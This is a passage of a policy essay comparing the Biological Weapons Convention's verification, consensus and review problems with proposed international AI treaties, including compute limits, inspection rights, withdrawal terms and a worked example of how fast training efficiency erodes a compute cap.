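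The final session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to agree on the report that week, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. The session was due to end on 11 December, and its outcome is not yet known. In August, Leonardo Bencini, president of the 2022 conference, had warned that the whole process risked "imploding" without agreement.

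### The US proposal for AI verification

In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC with an AI verification system. US officials held an event on the idea in Geneva that December, and an under secretary of state attended. CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025) reports that many aspects were still unresolved.

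AI could plausibly help with work that hardly anyone does now. A system could translate every CBM return, compare it with those from earlier years, and check it against scientific papers, satellite images and equipment purchases. Somebody would then notice if a country had declared no high-containment laboratory while its scientists were publishing from one. But governments would still have to let someone analyse the returns first.

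Screening also runs into Mahley's problem with numbers. If a system examined 10,000 legitimate facilities and wrongly flagged 1% of them, investigators would have to enter 100 facilities to rule them out. The system would still miss a secret laboratory that left no trace in the data. Software also couldn't reliably tell from outside whether a culture of anthrax was for a vaccine or a weapon. Even if an alarm was correct, other governments would have to believe it, and Russia or China would have little reason to trust a system that the United States had built. So AI might be useful to inspectors, but it can't replace the right to inspect.

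### How much is consensus to blame?

The simplest explanation is the veto, and the protocol's history partly supports it. In 2001 the United States stood against nearly every other delegation, and CBW Events argues that the Ad Hoc Group could have continued if it had not needed consensus. Its author, Richard Guthrie, wrote in 2026 that just a few delegations were delaying progress, and in August he named Iran and Russia as the two that had raised objections in recent sessions.

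The other governments could have got round the veto in 2001. A protocol binds only the states that join it, so the 50 or so supporters could have finished one among themselves. Pearson and colleagues urged them to complete the negotiation that year while asking the United States to reconsider, but they did not complete it. A likely reason is that a protocol without the United States would have left out the largest declared biodefence programme and a large part of the biotechnology industry. Adopting the protocol by majority vote would have had the same problem.

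The protocol also might not have won agreement even if the United States had stayed silent. Some delegations demanded that members give up their separate export controls once it took effect, and Mahley called any such weakening of existing tools unacceptable. Delegations still tie progress on one issue to progress on another. Many developing countries see peaceful cooperation, which Article X of the convention promises, as their return for accepting more oversight. Delegates now even rearrange paragraphs so that the science and cooperation mechanisms mirror each other. As a result, a dispute over trade sanctions can delay a scientific panel. Guthrie reports that a few delegates have privately wondered about moving some of the work to the Geneva Protocol, partly because it contains no promise of cooperation.

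Hostility between the major powers makes each of these bargains harder. Since 2022 Russia has accused the United States of running weapons work in Ukraine, and it wants CBM returns to cover military laboratories abroad. A week before the August 2026 session, Russian and Iranian ministers announced closer cooperation in several forums, including the BWC.

Staff turnover does less damage, but it wastes time. Before the 2022 conference, several organisations trained diplomats in how scientific advisory bodies work. In February 2026, CBW Events wrote that perhaps only a handful of the people in the room had received that training, and that inexperience was obvious in some speeches. Some small delegations have only one person available, who cannot follow five negotiations at once.

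Several delegations defend consensus as the foundation of multilateral work, and they have a good case on verification. Inspectors depend on the inspected state to let them in, and a government that has lost a vote can refuse to join the agreement. Russia kept inspectors out of its military laboratories even after agreeing to visits. Consensus also gives additional understandings much of their legal weight.

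The defence of consensus is much weaker for routine business. For three years running, Russia's objections over how observers may take part reduced the annual Meeting of States Parties to formalities, and the 2025 meeting opened and closed on the same day. A dozen or so delegations spoke there, and none explicitly supported Russia. States parties would need Russia's cooperation to inspect a Russian laboratory, but they don't need it to discuss a budget or hear from scientists. With majority voting, they could probably have set up a scientific advisory panel by now, though they still could not have got inspectors into the laboratories they most wanted to see.

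## Would the same path suit an AI treaty?

Governments could treat AI as they treated biological weapons, by agreeing on a short, broad treaty soon, leaving out whatever they could not settle, and strengthening it at regular conferences. Researchers who design AI treaties often look at the BWC, though mostly to learn what to avoid.

### What AI researchers take from the BWC

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares the BWC with four other arrangements, for nuclear safeguards, US and Russian nuclear arsenals, chemical weapons and arms-related exports. The paper concludes that the BWC failed to detect the Soviet programme because the treaty relied on governments to report on themselves, and that an AI agreement will need checks such as on-site inspections or continuous monitoring. It also argues that the BWC has struggled with synthetic biology, and that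 any AI institution should have strong technical staff.

The criticism about verification is right, but the cases cited to support it also show the limits of verification. Russia halted inspections under the New START nuclear treaty in 2022, and Syria went on using chemical weapons after joining a treaty with inspectors. Verification at least let other governments know that something was wrong. The criticism about technology is only partly right. The review conferences have kept the BWC's ban up to date with synthetic biology through their interpretations of Article I, but states parties still have no scientific body to tell them what the new techniques make possible.

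*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), the proceedings of a workshop that OpenAI co-hosted, lists the BWC among treaties with mechanisms for third-party verification, but the BWC has none. The mistake matters because the paper recommends voluntary measures, such as crisis hotlines and sharing incident reports, partly because these can "start small" and build into formal rules. The BWC's confidence-building measures started small in 1987 and have never become binding, and nobody checks them. The paper does identify a similar problem with system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's limits and test results, because outsiders have difficulty verifying them.

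In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas examine the framework convention, an approach similar to the BWC's in which governments first agree on general obligations, then add detail in protocols. Villalobos and Maas worry that a detailed AI treaty written in a hurry could fix the wrong rules in place for decades, because treaties with many members are hard to amend.

This is one version of what people who debate AI treaties call lock-in. The opposite version is that weak terms agreed early will persist, and the BWC is good evidence for it. The negotiators left out verification in 1972, and in 2026 states parties were still arguing about how to discuss it. Villalobos and Maas accept that framework conventions carry this risk too. The climate convention entered into force in 1994, but its Kyoto Protocol followed only in 2005 and the Paris Agreement in 2016. The ozone treaties went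 much faster, and the Montreal Protocol entered into force just four months after its parent convention.

They propose a hybrid. Where governments already agree, the first treaty would contain specific obligations and a way to verify them. On other issues, it would make general commitments and list the protocols that members must negotiate, perhaps by set dates. This is a sensible improvement on the BWC, but a deadline for negotiating can't force anyone to agree, and the BWC's Working Group missed its deadline in December 2025.

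### The case for starting with a weak treaty

The BWC's breadth is its most attractive feature. A ban on any AI that could escape human control, however developers built it, might outlast today's methods, as Article I has outlasted the biology of 1972. But Article I separates banned from permitted work by its purpose, which is a poor test for this danger because a company with peaceful aims could still train a system that it can't control. A test based on what the system can do would be better, except that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason for limiting computation instead. Its draft treaty caps the number of arithmetic operations that a developer may use to train a model. Inspectors can measure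 that number, but the cap would go out of date as training methods change, while a test based on purpose would not.

Another advantage of the BWC is that new members have to do little, which has probably helped it reach 189 states parties. An AI treaty on the same terms could give governments a common rule and a regular meeting fairly quickly. However, easy entry also suits a government that plans to cheat, as the Soviet Union did. For AI, the number of members matters less than whether the United States and China have joined and can check on each other.

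Additions that need no ratification would be even more useful for AI than for biology, because the rules will need changing more often. But if the original text gives inspectors no right to enter a data centre, an additional understanding can't create one. Governments could instead ratify inspection rights at the start, along with a power for a technical body to adjust the numbers in the treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention already has an easier procedure for technical changes than for amendments.

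### Optional reporting and the veto

An AI treaty modelled on the BWC would probably leave reporting optional in practice, which would be a serious gap if a country with large data centres chose not to report. The remedy is to make reporting binding from the start. The draft by Scher and colleagues would give each government 120 days to submit a register of its large clusters of AI chips, and would then require updates at least every 90 days.

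The veto is harder to remove. In November 2026 it decided the outcome of another review conference in Geneva, this one on AI and held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW has 128 parties, works by consensus and regulates particular weapons through protocols, such as the one its members added in 1995 to ban blinding lasers.

The members had set up an expert group on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human operator. In 2023 they told it to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). The group's chair told the preparatory committee that it adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026 (United Nations transcript). By then more than 70 states, 66 of them CCW parties, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text (Stop Killer Robots, 2026).

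In October, 50 states led by Ireland proposed that experts negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol to that year's annual meeting. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that Russia, the United States and Israel opposed setting a timetable for a binding instrument.

The conference opened on 16 November, and Russia held up the first day with a dispute over observers' rights (Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026), much as it had at the BWC's annual meetings. The conference ended just before 5 a.m. on 21 November, after an all-night session. Løvold (2026) writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia had refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. Delegates agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus,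 an instrument", without settling whether it would be legally binding. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) summarises the Guardian's account, which also reports the weaker wording and adds that an overwhelming majority had wanted a mandate for a binding treaty.

This was a defeat for the majority, but the members did not lose a mandate to negotiate, because they had never held one. They moved from drafting the elements of an instrument in 2023 to drafting the instrument itself three years later, which is a small step forward. The instrument could still become a binding protocol if every party agrees.

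Defenders of consensus can reply that a treaty on autonomous weapons means little without the countries that build them. The majority could still negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as governments dissatisfied with the CCW's rules on landmines did in the 1990s. The United States, Russia and China have never joined the resulting ban. Such a ban can still protect people by reducing the number of countries that use a weapon. A similar treaty would do much less about advanced AI, because a single developer outside it could create the danger that its members had agreed to avoid.

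### How quickly a compute limit goes out of date

The BWC's five-year review cycle might be its worst feature for an AI treaty. Developers keep finding better training methods, so they need less computation each year to reach the same level of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated that training efficiency improves about sixfold a year.

Suppose that some dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, and that a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴, the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. The treaty starts with a wide margin, because the capability needs 100 times more computation than anyone may use. If efficiency improves sixfold every year, the computation needed after *t* years is 10²⁶ divided by 6 to the power *t*:

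| Years after the limit takes effect | Operations needed for the capability | What a run at the 10²⁴ limit is worth in today's operations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 2.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 5 | 1.3 × 10²² | 7.8 × 10²⁷ |

The capability drops below the limit after about 2.6 years. A conference held after one year could still lower the limit in time, but one held after three years would be about five months too late, and one held after five years would be almost two and a half years too late. After five years, the limit would have to fall by a factor of nearly 8,000 to restore the original margin. Delegates would find that hard to accept because it would outlaw much previously legal training, and under the BWC's rules any one of them could block it.

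This assumes that the sixfold rate holds every year and applies to the capability in question. A treaty might slow that rate, especially if it also restricts research. At a threefold rate, the capability would take about 4.2 years to fall below the limit, and at a twofold rate about 6.6 years, so a conference every three years would be soon enough in both cases. Even then, members would have to agree to lower the limit in time.

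### Two designs for an AI treaty

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute cite the BWC as a precedent for their review clause. Their draft calls for a conference every three years because AI changes quickly, and they say even this interval may be too long.

The proposed treaty would not rely on the conference for urgent changes, however. If waiting would create a security risk, the head of the treaty's technical body could immediately change the compute limits, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundaries of banned research. The change would last 30 days. After that it would need the approval of an executive council, initially made up of the United States and China.

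This removes most of the delay and limits the veto to two governments. If the technical body lowered the limit and either government objected, the old limit would return within a month. Both governments would also have to agree to any amendment, which other members could only recommend. Another version of the draft lets the council change technical definitions by majority vote, but allows any member to block an amendment to the main text. That would be fairer to smaller countries, but it would bring back the BWC's problem for anything important.

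The veto also affects inspections. Under the draft, the council must agree unanimously before inspectors visit a suspected secret site, so the United States or China could refuse a visit to one of its own. The draft models these visits on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but there, as Wasil and colleagues explain, stopping an inspection takes a three-quarters majority of the executive council. The draft is stricter about declared training runs. Any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, so an objection would prevent the training itself, rather than a new rule as in the BWC.

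Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, focuses on how an agreement should end. Finke examined the BWC and a range of other weapons and environmental treaties, and found that none specifies conditions under which its purpose is fulfilled and it ends. The BWC doesn't need such conditions because nobody expects biological weapons to become acceptable, but governments that limit AI will want to know when they can relax those limits.

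Finke recommends a five-year term. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the compute limit, and these would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If governments could not agree on the conditions by the end of the term, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it expire.

An expiry date forces governments to decide, which a BWC conference often fails to do, but it also makes failure more dangerous. When a BWC conference fails, the 1972 ban stays in force, whereas in Finke's design a few governments could end the limits altogether by refusing both the conditions and an extension. Finke suggests that a chosen subset of members could decide if unanimity looks too unlikely. The recommendation has no procedure for lowering the limit during the five years, although Finke acknowledges that AI would keep improving under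 a fixed limit.

| Weakness of the BWC | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|
| Slow reviews | Three-yearly conference, with emergency changes in between | Remains: main decision after five years |
| Veto | Confined to the United States and China | Remains, unless a subset of members decides |
| No verification | Chip registers, monitoring and inspections, but either power can refuse a visit to a suspected site | Left to other proposals |

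The two designs also differ on withdrawal. The BWC requires three months' notice, and Finke recommends four because the fastest-built leading AI data centre so far took about that long. Scher and colleagues' draft requires twelve, during which the departing country would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. A government determined to leave might well refuse, and the draft goes much further than the BWC by allowing other members to respond with sabotage or military force as a last resort.

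### How AI differs from biological weapons

Governments gave up little when they agreed to ban biological weapons. The United States had already renounced its own in 1969, partly because officials saw little military use for them, and the treaty left the drug and vaccine industries alone. A limit on AI training would restrict the AI industry's main product. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would sacrifice useful AI, give up the US lead and impose costs on companies and financial markets. So governments have much stronger reasons to refuse such a treaty, or to cheat on it. AI's commercial value also gives them something to bargain with, and Villalobos and Maas suggest making access to markets conditional on compliance.

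Private companies do most AI development, as Shoker and colleagues point out. A government can report on its own biodefence laboratories, but it would depend on companies to tell it what they are training. Inspectors would also see more commercial secrets than they would have during the visits the United States rejected in 2001. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a developer planning a training run above 10²² operations would have to show inspectors all its training code and data. Inspectors could review these on site but could not take copies, though a company might still fear that a rival government would learn its methods.

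Only a few countries matter at the frontier of AI, which makes a first agreement easier to imagine. Finke puts Chinese models about seven months behind American ones on average, and Scher and colleagues estimate that a US pause on its own might gain around six months before a Chinese company caught up. The American and Chinese governments could therefore settle much of the substance between themselves, without waiting for 189 countries to agree. Their agreement would also be more fragile, because it would lose most of its value if either left.

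The biggest advantage an AI treaty would have over the Biological Weapons Convention is that the hardware is easier to see. A biological weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine plant, but training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips, which come from a few manufacturers and use a lot of electricity. Mahley's argument that inspectors would have too many sites to choose from is much weaker for AI.

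A treaty would have to control more than hardware, though. Anyone can copy a trained model once its developer has published it, and Scher and colleagues accept that governments could not stop people from using models already released. Better training methods would also make monitoring chips less effective, because the same capability would take less computation. The draft leaves clusters equivalent to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips unmonitored. Such a cluster cost about $500,000 in 2025 and could complete a training run of 10²² operations in around a week. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, then after five years the same cluster could reach a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today in about nine days.
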